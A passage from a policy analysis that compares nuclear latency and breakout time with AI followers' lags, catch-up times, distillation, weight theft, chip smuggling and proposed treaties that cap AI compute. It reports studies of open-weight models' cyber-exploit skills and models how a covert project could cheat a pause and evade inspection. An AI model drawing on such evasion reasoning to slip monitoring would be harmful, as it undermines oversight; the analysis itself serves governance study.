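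The two wars are therefore strong evidence against relying on latency for protection from a powerful enemy that expects a short war and doubts the latent state's promises. They are much weaker evidence against Japan's approach, because no country is considering an air strike on Rokkasho and Japan's hedge is largely a signal to its own ally.

### South Korea's argument over enrichment and reprocessing

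South Korea has a large nuclear power industry and capable missiles, but no enrichment or reprocessing plant. The United States gave Japan long-term consent for both technologies in 1988. It has not done the same for South Korea, although it said in November 2025 that it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing there. Many South Korean politicians and some former officials openly want "nuclear latency", by which they mean the ability to build weapons.

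Advocates of South Korean enrichment and reprocessing have a reasonable case. North Korea's arsenal is growing, and South Korea depends on the United States, whose promises look less certain than they did. With its own enrichment plant already built, South Korea could respond much sooner if the United States abandoned the alliance. Advocates can also point out that Japan has had both technologies for decades without losing American protection, and that South Korea's reactors rely on imported enriched fuel.

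South Korea offers some evidence that hinting at a bomb works. In January 2023, President Yoon Suk Yeol said that the country might build its own nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat worsened. In April, the United States agreed to consult Seoul more closely on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. South Korea had no plant that could make fissile material, so its industry and the prospect of a change in policy seem to have been enough. This supports the argument that hedging brings benefits but weakens the argument that South Korea needs enrichment to get them.

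The strongest argument against South Korean latency is that it would be a weak deterrent. North Korea could fire a nuclear missile within minutes, while South Korea would need weeks or months to build its first bomb. Latency might make Pyongyang more wary of a long-term arms race, but South Korea could not use it to respond to a nuclear attack. The enrichment plant would also be an obvious target in a crisis. South Korea would still depend on American weapons while it built its own, and Washington would be most annoyed with it during that period.

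The campaign for latency may also defeat its own purpose. Levite and Dalton note that it complicates the peaceful case for South Korean enrichment. To get permission to make reactor fuel, Seoul must persuade Washington that it does not want a bomb, but the movement's supporters say publicly that they want the option to build one. This is a form of Volpe's problem, because statements that make the threat to build a bomb more credible also make it harder to believe a promise not to.

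Insurance hedging makes better sense for South Korea than hard hedging because its security depends heavily on its alliance with the United States. Fuel-making plants would help mainly if that alliance ended. Their appeal therefore depends mostly on how likely South Koreans think an American withdrawal is, which centrifuge counts don't measure.

### Telling a hedger from a builder

A hedger may want only a short breakout time, so reaching one does not show that a country will go on to build a bomb. Suppose ten countries are developing enrichment, of which eight are hedgers and two intend to build weapons. Six of the hedgers and both builders cut their breakout time to a month. The chance that a country with a one-month breakout time is a builder is then two in eight, or 25 percent, only slightly above the 20 percent for all ten countries. If both builders but only one of the hedgers go on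 to practise making bomb cores, the chance that a country doing so is a builder is two in three.

For this reason, Levite and Dalton want intelligence agencies to pay much more attention to weapon design, delivery systems and military preparations. They also suggest three tests for a civil programme: whether its activities suit their stated purpose, whether they together form a known route to a bomb, and whether the programme has the usual features of peaceful work, such as proper safety and liability arrangements. A careful hedger could pass all three, but only by building a more expensive and more open programme.

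Their other proposals would make it harder to reach the threshold without explanation. States that enrich above 20 percent or separate plutonium would accept special transparency rules and limits on their stocks. Any large fuel-making programme would need a demonstrated commercial purpose. Governments could agree to phase out the conversion of fissile material to metal, with exceptions. A standing body under the UN Security Council could investigate weapon work that the IAEA has no routine mandate to examine.

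Levite and Dalton consider an outright ban on threshold status infeasible and expect strong resistance to new rules while the nuclear powers are expanding their own arsenals. The Security Council body looks especially unlikely, since Russia and China have just opposed the IAEA board's resolution on Iran. Suppliers could more easily offer better terms to countries that do without fuel-making plants, although that would not persuade a government that wants the plants for security reasons.

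The rules must also account for military uses that the NPT permits. A state may withdraw nuclear material from normal safeguards to fuel a submarine, and Brazil's navy already runs an enrichment plant intended partly for that purpose. South Korea wants nuclear-powered submarines too. If it built an enrichment plant to fuel them or its power stations, its breakout time could fall sharply without any decision to make weapons. A plant just large enough to supply one big power reactor has a capacity of very roughly 120,000 SWU a year, enough to produce a first significant quantity from natural uranium in little more than two weeks. A forecaster would learn more about the chance of a South Korean bomb from the state of the American alliance than from this breakout time, which would mainly show how little warning there would be if the alliance failed.

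## Fixed thresholds and moving frontiers in measuring AI followers

A state seeking its first bomb has a fixed target, because the amount of uranium it needs does not rise when the United States or Russia improves its arsenal. A company or country trying to catch up in artificial intelligence (AI) may also have a fixed target, such as a model that can do a particular task, or it may be trying to match a leader that keeps advancing. A follower that is a year away from a fixed target may still never match the leader.

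Developers train an AI model by running a vast number of calculations on specialized chips, and the total is the model's training compute. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can cheaply pass on some of the stronger model's abilities.

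In cyberattacks, reaching a fixed level of capability often matters more than keeping up with the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of the research group's findings, reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3's cyber skills were six to seven months behind those of the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, but that lag did not protect people with unpatched browsers. The lag matters more to a company selling AI services, which has to compete with whatever its rivals offer now.

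### A follower with a tenth of the compute

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the training compute that a capability requires today. Better methods divide the requirement by a factor $a$ each year, a gain known as algorithmic efficiency, and the follower's own compute grows by a factor $c$. If the capability needs $R$ times the compute the follower has now, the follower reaches it after

$$T = \frac{\ln R}{\ln a + \ln c}$$

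years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in the follower's compute | Time to the fixed capability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | None | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | None | 1.3 years |
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.0 years |

Unlike this falling requirement, the separative work needed to enrich uranium for a first bomb stays the same from year to year, however much centrifuges improve.

Now suppose a leader already has the capability, and that efficiency and both sides' compute all triple every year. The follower reaches today's frontier in 1.0 years, but by then the leader has advanced further and still has ten times as much compute. The follower's lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current capability. It starts at 1.0 years and stays there as long as both improve at the same rate.

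A follower can catch the leader only by improving faster. If its compute grew fivefold a year, it would reach today's frontier in about ten months but would need about four and a half years to catch the leader. If export controls kept its compute flat, its lag would grow by six months every year, but it would still reach today's frontier in 2.1 years. A government worried about one dangerous capability should therefore not be reassured by a growing lag.

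The formula assumes that only compute and methods matter, and that the follower learns of better methods as soon as the leader does. Secrecy would slow the follower down, while distillation or stolen weights would speed it up.

### How fast efficiency improves

The efficiency rate is hard to estimate. One way is to compare how much compute two models with similar scores took. Epoch AI publishes both figures for many models. Its scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests). The yearly gains below follow from Epoch's data.

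| Earlier model | Later model with a similar or higher score | Reduction in compute | Time between them | Implied gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B, July 2023 | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, September 2024 | 3.2 times | 14 months | 2.7 times |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 6.4 times | 21 months | At least 2.8 times |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Mixtral 8x22B, April 2024 | 9.1 times | 10 months | About 14 times |
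| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.3 times | 3 months | About 4,000 times |

The last figure is not a rate of progress. DeepSeek may already have had more efficient methods than Anthropic, the developer of Claude, or it may have learned from other companies' models. The compute estimates may also be wrong, and the one for Mixtral is speculative. Comparisons over longer periods are more reliable because they spread a one-off difference between two companies over more time. They suggest a gain of about threefold a year. A sixfold gain is possible, but four pairs of models are too few to establish it.

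### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. The open-weight model passed this generous test if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of simulations that resampled the benchmark scores. When the researchers instead required its own score to be higher than the leading model's, the lag rose to six months.

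Comparing trends gives a slightly longer lag. The average gap was 8 ECI points, and Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points are about seven months of progress. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the Substack writer scaling01 prefers to compare fitted trend lines because they better reflect the larger trend, but acknowledges that they can hide a break in it. The choice of method alone can therefore move the estimate from four months to seven.

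*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only cyber skills, measured on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model has to attack by itself. One of these networks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. AISI had previously measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

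Other estimates compare countries. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used nine benchmarks, including two it considered uncontaminated, meaning developers could not have trained their models on the answers.

| Who measured, and when | Follower and leader | Basis | Lag |
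|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Epoch AI, from 2023 | Chinese and American models | The same index | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models | Nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
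| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Index of cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

The shorter estimates are probably too low as measures of general ability. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on the public ones. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so a lag behind released models understates the lag behind the real frontier. However, AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

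A follower can also be close behind on one kind of task and far behind on another, a difference that a single lag for "Chinese AI" would hide. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models. But when AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks, it was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

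### Why a lag is not a catch-up time

A lag describes the past, while a catch-up time forecasts how long a follower would need to reach a stated level. The two are equal only if the follower advances as fast over the coming months as the leader did over the previous ones. In the worked example, both are 1.0 years when the follower's compute triples annually like the leader's. If the follower's compute stops growing today, its lag today is still 1.0 years, but its catch-up time to today's frontier rises to 2.1 years.

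AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before similar cyber skills become available without safeguards. The lag is a reasonable first guess at the length of this response window if open-weight developers keep up their recent pace, but they may not. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether they will match the large jumps in cyber skill that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed in April 2026.

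Measured lags are also surprisingly short given how little compute the followers have. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is estimated to have used about an eleventh of the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5, but it scored within two points of GPT-5 on the ECI less than six months later.

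In the worked example, a tenfold shortage of compute produces a lag of just over a year. For the same shortage to produce a lag of only seven months, the leader's compute and efficiency together would have to improve about 52-fold a year instead of nine-fold. A more likely explanation for the shorter lag is that followers get some of their ability from the leaders, through distillation or published research, or that benchmark scores overstate the followers' ability. If followers rely heavily on the leaders' models, a lag measured while those models keep appearing is a poor guide to how fast the followers would advance without them, for example during a pause.

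### Distillation, weights and smuggled chips

Distillation reduces the compute a follower needs to gain abilities that appear in a stronger model's outputs. It works less well for abilities that are hidden or that the stronger model refuses to use. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on exploits, which would make sense if the models it learned from had rarely written any. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model's outputs. By itself, it gives the follower little that the stronger model lacks, so it is more useful for staying close behind than for taking the lead.

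A follower that obtains a model's weights has that model's abilities almost at once. A.Q. Khan's customers needed years to understand the centrifuges they had bought, whereas an engineer can run a model without knowing how its developers trained it. AISI notes that a developer cannot withdraw released weights and that users can often remove the safeguards easily. Running the model can also be cheap. A long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for either Opus model.

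Stolen weights would have the same effect as published ones. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers whether China could stay close to the United States by stealing weights, even while AI systems were rapidly improving their successors. He also gives the counterargument that China's shortage of compute might leave it uncompetitive even with the same models. A country with fewer chips can run fewer copies and has less compute to train the next model. Theft is therefore a much more reliable way for a follower to reach a fixed threshold than to keep up with a leader.

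Smuggled chips increase the follower's own compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute.

The researchers estimated the quantity in two ways. First, they listed alleged diversions from legitimate supply chains and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. Second, they estimated how many vendors were selling smuggled chips in China and how many each sold, which gave about 700,000. The estimates overlap, but both depend on guesses about activity that people try to hide. Two alleged schemes account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in the documented diversions, and the researchers thought that between 10 and 80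 percent of all diversion had been detected.

By their figures, the median amount raised China's compute by roughly 55 percent. In the worked example, where efficiency triples each year and compute doesn't otherwise grow, China would reach a fixed capability about five months sooner, with a full range of two to nine months. These figures assume one developer could use all of China's chips, so the benefit to any real company would depend on its share. Smuggled chips are still useful sooner than Khan's centrifuge parts, because they arrive finished and working.

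### "AI latency" for Europe

European governments and companies depend heavily on foreign AI models and could lose access to them in a dispute. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, a Lawfare article, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) propose that a coalition of European countries prepare by developing "AI latency". They mean the capacity to replace a lost model quickly with one that is good enough, without trying to match the leaders. They reject full independence as unaffordable, citing an estimate that it would take $300 billion and a decade of investment. They borrow the idea of AI latency from nuclear latency, and their clearest example of the latter is Japan.

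Under their plan, the coalition would run a permanent programme to distil and adapt open-weight models, invest in shared datasets and computing, and keep specialists in every stage of building a model. Its governments would practise switching between suppliers. Members would also agree in advance on what should trigger a rapid expansion, such as sudden export restrictions. They want something like NATO's Article 5, the mutual defence clause, because arguing about whether a crisis had begun would use up the time that the preparations were meant to save.

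This would give Europe much of the insurance that Japan gets from hedging. If a tax office uses a model to sort correspondence, a replacement that can do the job today can probably still do it next year. Nobody can take back open-weight models that Europe has already downloaded, and by most current estimates the best of them are only four to eight months behind the frontier. Officials who had practised switching models could do it quickly.

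A stored model gives Europe weaker insurance where it has to compete, as in network defense, because defenders need better models as attackers' models improve. If the frontier keeps advancing by 14 ECI points a year, a stored model that starts six months behind will be 18 months behind after a year. A first nuclear bomb loses value much more slowly, since it can destroy a city even if the enemy has thousands of better ones.

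Training a replacement from scratch is also harder to put off until a crisis. A coalition that had a tenth of the necessary compute and could get no more chips would need about two years to reach a fixed capability, if efficiency tripled annually. An export ban that triggered the plan might well cover chips too, so the shared computing has to exist beforehand, just as Japan's short route to a bomb depends on plutonium it already owns.

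Ward-Jackson and McBride also say that AI latency would provide deterrence. It could discourage a supplier from threatening a cutoff, because the threat is less useful against customers who can switch. But a modest replacement model would not deter an invasion or a missile attack, as advocates of nuclear latency hope the threat to build a bomb would. It also gives rivals much less reason to attack first than nuclear latency does. The proposal makes good sense as a way to secure a backup supply, but much less as a way to gain the strategic influence of a threshold state.

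### What outsiders can observe

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and count centrifuges. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear experience and finds that verification is a recurring difficulty. Software is intangible and changes quickly, and private companies develop much of it. Many proposals therefore focus on chips, which are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain.

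The reviewed works disagree about how well this would succeed. Baker argues that governments could reduce the problem to a level that nuclear arms control has already handled, if they focused on hardware and prepared the technical methods early. Sastry and colleagues also favour chip controls, but note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They add that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls.

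| Nuclear programme | AI counterpart | Which is easier to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Chips | Fissile material, which is radioactive and under safeguards in most states |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre for training | Probably a large data centre, since a small centrifuge plant fits in an ordinary building |
| Weapon design | Training methods | Neither, because people can store and copy both electronically |
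| Finished bomb | Trained weights | The bomb, because weights can cross a border over a network |
| First test | First model to pass a threshold | The test |

An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute emphasizes the difference in the last row. British and American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by catching radioactive debris in paper filters. According to the essay, nothing similar is likely to reveal the first superintelligence, an AI system that surpasses people in every intellectual field, and people will probably recognize it gradually. Delaney adds that superintelligence has no discrete threshold. Even the point where AI systems start to speed up their own development is fuzzy, so a government could cross it without an obvious event for rivals to react to. He also thinks China could follow much American progress through espionage.

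Once a company releases a model, outsiders can measure its abilities far better than they can measure a secret warhead. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so analysts can estimate AI lags to within a few months. They have no such access to unreleased models.

Scale also makes AI easier to monitor at first. One significant quantity of highly enriched uranium would fit in a car, while training a leading model takes a large number of chips. Inspectors could therefore lose track of a few hundred chips without missing a frontier project. But the number of chips needed for a fixed capability falls as methods improve. If a capability takes 100,000 chips today and efficiency triples every year, it will take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, even if chips get no faster.

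## Breakout time in proposed agreements to limit AI

The number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, so an agreement to limit AI cannot rely on one permanent cap. Some proposals therefore use breakout time, a concept from nuclear diplomacy, to assess how long a government or company that broke the agreement would need to develop dangerous AI capabilities, and whether others could stop it first.

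### A cap set by time

The most direct proposal appeared in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, and is modeled on the JCPOA's one-year breakout target. Governments would cap AI at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach dangerous capability. The author defines dangerous capability as AI that can either improve itself without human help or enable biological attacks on people.

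The author prefers this to a cap just below the dangerous level because existing models already help researchers build their successors. Going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to that level would therefore take less time than going from 60 to 80 percent. A model at 80 percent might be harmless in itself, but a cap there could leave too little time to catch anyone who went further.

The target breakout time is longer than the one for Iran because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment. The author wants to be confident of at least one year in practice, and so prefers a three-year target that might yield only one year to a one-year target that might yield only four months.

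Governments could lengthen breakout time by lowering the cap or by limiting how many chips anyone may hold. They would also adjust these limits as methods improved. Suppose the cap allows Model 8, which is 20 percent more powerful than Model 7, and someone leaks a method that makes training 20 percent more efficient. The supervising authority might then order companies to delete Model 8's weights and go back to Model 7. If someone released an open-weight model above the cap, nobody could recall it, so the authority would reduce the permitted number of chips instead.

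The author admits that the proposal is underspecified and that its one-year minimum is arbitrary. The author also thinks it starts from a bad position, because self-improving AI is only one to two years away at current rates. The author's instinct is therefore to destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

Even that might not be enough, because open-weight models would remain, and the author puts them six to eight months behind. Adding this to one or two years gives 18 to 32 months, so even the two-year minimum would require either the more hopeful estimate to be right or a cut in chips. Deletion would also gain less time against the companies that trained the deleted models, since their engineers would remember how to train them.

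### Caps on computing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit that would be easier to check. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. By the paper's figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the agreement would have banned it.

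Under the agreement, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. If each chip does roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, 10²⁴ operations. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass the upper threshold in little more than a day. These times are theoretical minimums, and passing the upper threshold would not by itself produce a dangerous model. But the comparison shows that the agreement lengthens breakout time mainly by keeping large numbers of chips under inspection.

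Better methods would gradually make both thresholds less effective. Scher and colleagues use a threefold gain in efficiency each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, could do what a run of 10²⁴ does today. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

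The proposed agreement would ban research that advances general AI. According to the proposal, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also look for unapproved methods in the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows, because new methods would be evidence of banned research.

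Scher and colleagues concede that leaving existing chips in place might make breakout time too short. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to leave the chips in place to preserve useful AI, and they rely on strong verification and enforcement to make up for the shorter warning.

### Plan A's covert project

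The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a different plan in July 2026 as a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to it, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to put their chips in data centres that both countries can audit. They raise a shared cap on AI capability until the mid-2030s, then pause when AI is at about the level of top human experts. They use those systems to work on making more powerful AI safe, and lift the pause in 2040.

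The group assumes that China would cheat as much as it could. Its median estimate is that a covert project would have the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, before accounting for detection. The group thinks a competent Chinese effort that started a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

Alexander uses a figure just above that range. He reports that the group expects governments to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project with the other 1.5 percent would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. Such a sneakout would take far longer than the weeks or months a hidden centrifuge cascade might need to enrich Iran's 60 percent uranium.

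The decade depends partly on how much extra chips speed up research. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress. On that assumption, the decade would shrink to about five years if governments failed to trace 6 percent of chips instead of 1.5 percent. A secret improvement in methods could shorten the time further.

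Past smuggling suggests that tracing chips would be hard. Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and news reports of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China by the end of 2025, less than half of its median estimate of the true total. But outside investigators looking for illegal shipments had much less access than inspectors would have under Plan A, and most of the world's chips were never smuggled.

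Plan A deliberately lets computing power grow while holding back improvements in methods. A covert project can copy published methods but not chips, so it falls further behind as the declared data centres grow. But a government that openly abandoned the deal could turn all its declared chips to research. Tom Davidson, a critic of this part of the plan, calls the extra computing power "dry tinder". To address this risk, Plan A places each side's newest computers where the other side can reach them, so that a government that broke the deal could lose them.

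The same trade-off arose with Iran's declared and hidden plants. More declared computing makes sneakout less useful but open breakout faster. Plan A's choice makes sense if governments can credibly threaten the declared data centres, but is otherwise dangerous.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

Gan quantifies the danger from growing compute in a working paper dated November 2026. In the paper, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast when the follower is far behind and slows as the follower catches up.

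Write $G$ for the gap when the leader halts, $a$ for the speed of the follower's own research, and $d$ for the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt is $u = dG/a$. If $a$ and $d$ stay constant, the follower catches up after

$$T = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{d}$$

months. Before the halt, a follower that kept pace with the leader was moving at speed $a + dG$, so its lag was $G/(a + dG)$. For a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12, $u$ has to be about 3.9 and $d$ about 0.13. Diffusion then supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

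| Months after the leader halts | Share of the gap left | Follower's speed, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 59% | 67% |
| 6 | 31% | 45% |
| 9 | 12% | 30% |
| 12 | 0% | 20% |

The follower covers about two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. It slows down because there is less and less left to learn from the leader. At its original speed, it would have caught up in six months.

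Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent, so the model does not establish that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. The result, 80 percent, is plausible because followers with far less compute have stayed surprisingly close to the leaders, but nobody has measured it. For the same catch-up time, a four-month lag would imply 94 percent diffusion and an eight-month lag would imply 58 percent.

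### How the response window shrinks

Suppose the leader and the follower both agree to pause. Their models stay the same, but in Gan's main example both keep adding chips, and compute doubles every six months. Because quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, the follower's potential research speed doubles every year. If it then cheats, it starts just as far behind as when the pause began but catches up faster.

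In the simple formula, one year of pause doubles $a$ and cuts catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2. A second year doubles $a$ again and cuts it to 5.1. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up as the follower's AI improves, gives 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Catch-up time falls by less than half each year because the follower's own research gets faster but diffusion does not.

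The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own research. If the follower starts cheating a year into the pause and inspectors take ten months to find out, they are more than a month too late. Ten months would have been soon enough if the cheating had started when the pause did. An outsider comparing the two countries' models would see no change, so the visible lead is a poor guide to how much warning there would be.

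In this model, the window would stop shrinking under a freeze on compute, or under a falling cap of the kind proposed in September if governments lowered it fast enough. It would keep shrinking under a fixed cap if data centres kept growing.

### Where month 18.9 comes from

Gan then asks how long two governments would choose to keep such an agreement. In the main example, compliance by both is worth 2.5 to each, a race 1.0, and successful cheating 3.2. A government that cheats and is caught ends up in a race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught within the response window reaches 32 percent, because the cheat can then expect

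$$0.32 \times 1.0 + 0.68 \times 3.2 \approx 2.5$$

A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to give the same chance of detecting a secret programme in time. At the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, inspectors must be able to discover a secret programme in about 31 months on average. After two years of pause, that average must fall to about 15 months.

The governments also have to be willing to pay for monitoring. An agreement is worth 1.5 more to each of them than a race, and at Gan's assumed price this buys monitoring that discovers a secret programme in 18 months on average. This deters cheating only while the follower's catch-up time is at least 6.9 months. The catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9, and from then on monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

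| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would gain 55 percent of control in a race, not 50 | 10.8 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
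| The follower has the leader's compute and relies only on its own research | Never holds |

The 18.9-month figure is only an illustration, because Gan assumed the values that governments place on each outcome, the cost of monitoring, the growth of compute and the leader's 12-month response window. Gan calls the result a conditional boundary rather than an estimate of how long a treaty would last. The figure is not a finding about real agreements, and it does not show that Plan A's pause of about five years must fail.

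Deterrence is also a weak standard. With a 32 percent chance of detection, a government that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of success. That might be acceptable for a tariff agreement, but hardly for one meant to prevent a catastrophe. Reducing the chance of success to 10 percent would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as the governments in the example would pay for, even on the first day.

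The threat to punish cheating may also not be credible, because the only punishment in the model is to resume the race. Gan also tries the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower cheat than resume the race, so its threat is not credible until about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. The agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Real governments could also respond with sanctions, sabotage or force, as Scher and colleagues propose, and those threats might be more credible.

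Catch-up time shrinks during a pause if the follower keeps gaining computing power. This is the more robust result, because it follows almost directly from that assumption and does not depend on the payoffs.

### What would count as breaking out

A nuclear breakout ends when a state has a significant quantity of fissile material, but AI has no agreed equivalent. In the September proposal, breakout ends with self-improving AI or AI that can help with biological attacks. In *Introducing Plan A*, it ends with a decisive strategic advantage, and in Gan, it ends when the follower overtakes the leader's frozen model.

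These endpoints can give very different results. In Gan's main example, a follower that starts cheating on the first day passes the halted leader after 12 months. But if the leader waits for the three-year pause to end, it is still the first to build AI better than human experts in every field, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster than the follower's. The cheating matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. For example, a country could use a temporary lead in cyberattacks to damage its rival.

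Defenders of a breakout clock for AI can reply that the significant quantity used in nuclear estimates is also a convention. States have built bombs with less, and negotiators still used the figure. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they choose a low threshold for that reason. This is a good defence of a legal limit, which only has to be clear and cautious, but a weaker one of a clock, because negotiators who disagree about the endpoint could be years apart on the time remaining.

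### Progress that speeds up progress

A better AI model can help build the next one, whereas enriched uranium does not make centrifuges spin faster. In the scenario that Gan uses, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating the work of machine learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A small error in estimating a permitted model's capabilities could therefore remove most of the expected warning time.

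Iran's last enrichment steps were also very short, because 98 percent of the necessary work had already been done on its stock of 60 percent uranium. The important difference is that physicists can calculate how much enrichment work remains, while nobody has a comparable formula for AI research. The estimates of 15 months and three months rest on assumptions. This uncertainty is a reason to set a cap early, but it also makes it harder to persuade governments that a particular cap is necessary.

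### Hidden methods and copied weights

Inspectors can count chips, but a better training method may be known only to a few researchers. Scher and colleagues would ban research into such methods, while Plan A would make it public so that no company or government could hide a breakthrough. A ban may lead researchers to work in secret, and a discovery could then shorten breakout time without anyone outside knowing. Publication keeps estimates of breakout time accurate but gives any covert project the same methods.

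Stealing model weights could immediately shorten a follower's breakout time. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission on China, argued that China's motives for stealing AI technology were growing, partly because the best models had become useful in cyberattacks. Anthropic had also kept Mythos from general release, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. A cap on AI capabilities could also strengthen the motive for theft, because the most capable permitted model would be a valuable starting point for anyone planning to exceed the cap.

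Plan A would keep models in data centres with connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. If this worked, theft would be much less of a problem for new models. It would do nothing about weights already released or stolen, so any estimate of breakout time would have to start from those models.

### The case for counting chips

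The best reply to these objections is that AI depends on a supply chain with very few suppliers. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. It produces about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and relies on a single German supplier, Zeiss, for their optics. By contrast, according to Kemp, nearly all states could build basic centrifuges. A government could hide chips it already had, but it would struggle to build a secret industry to make more.

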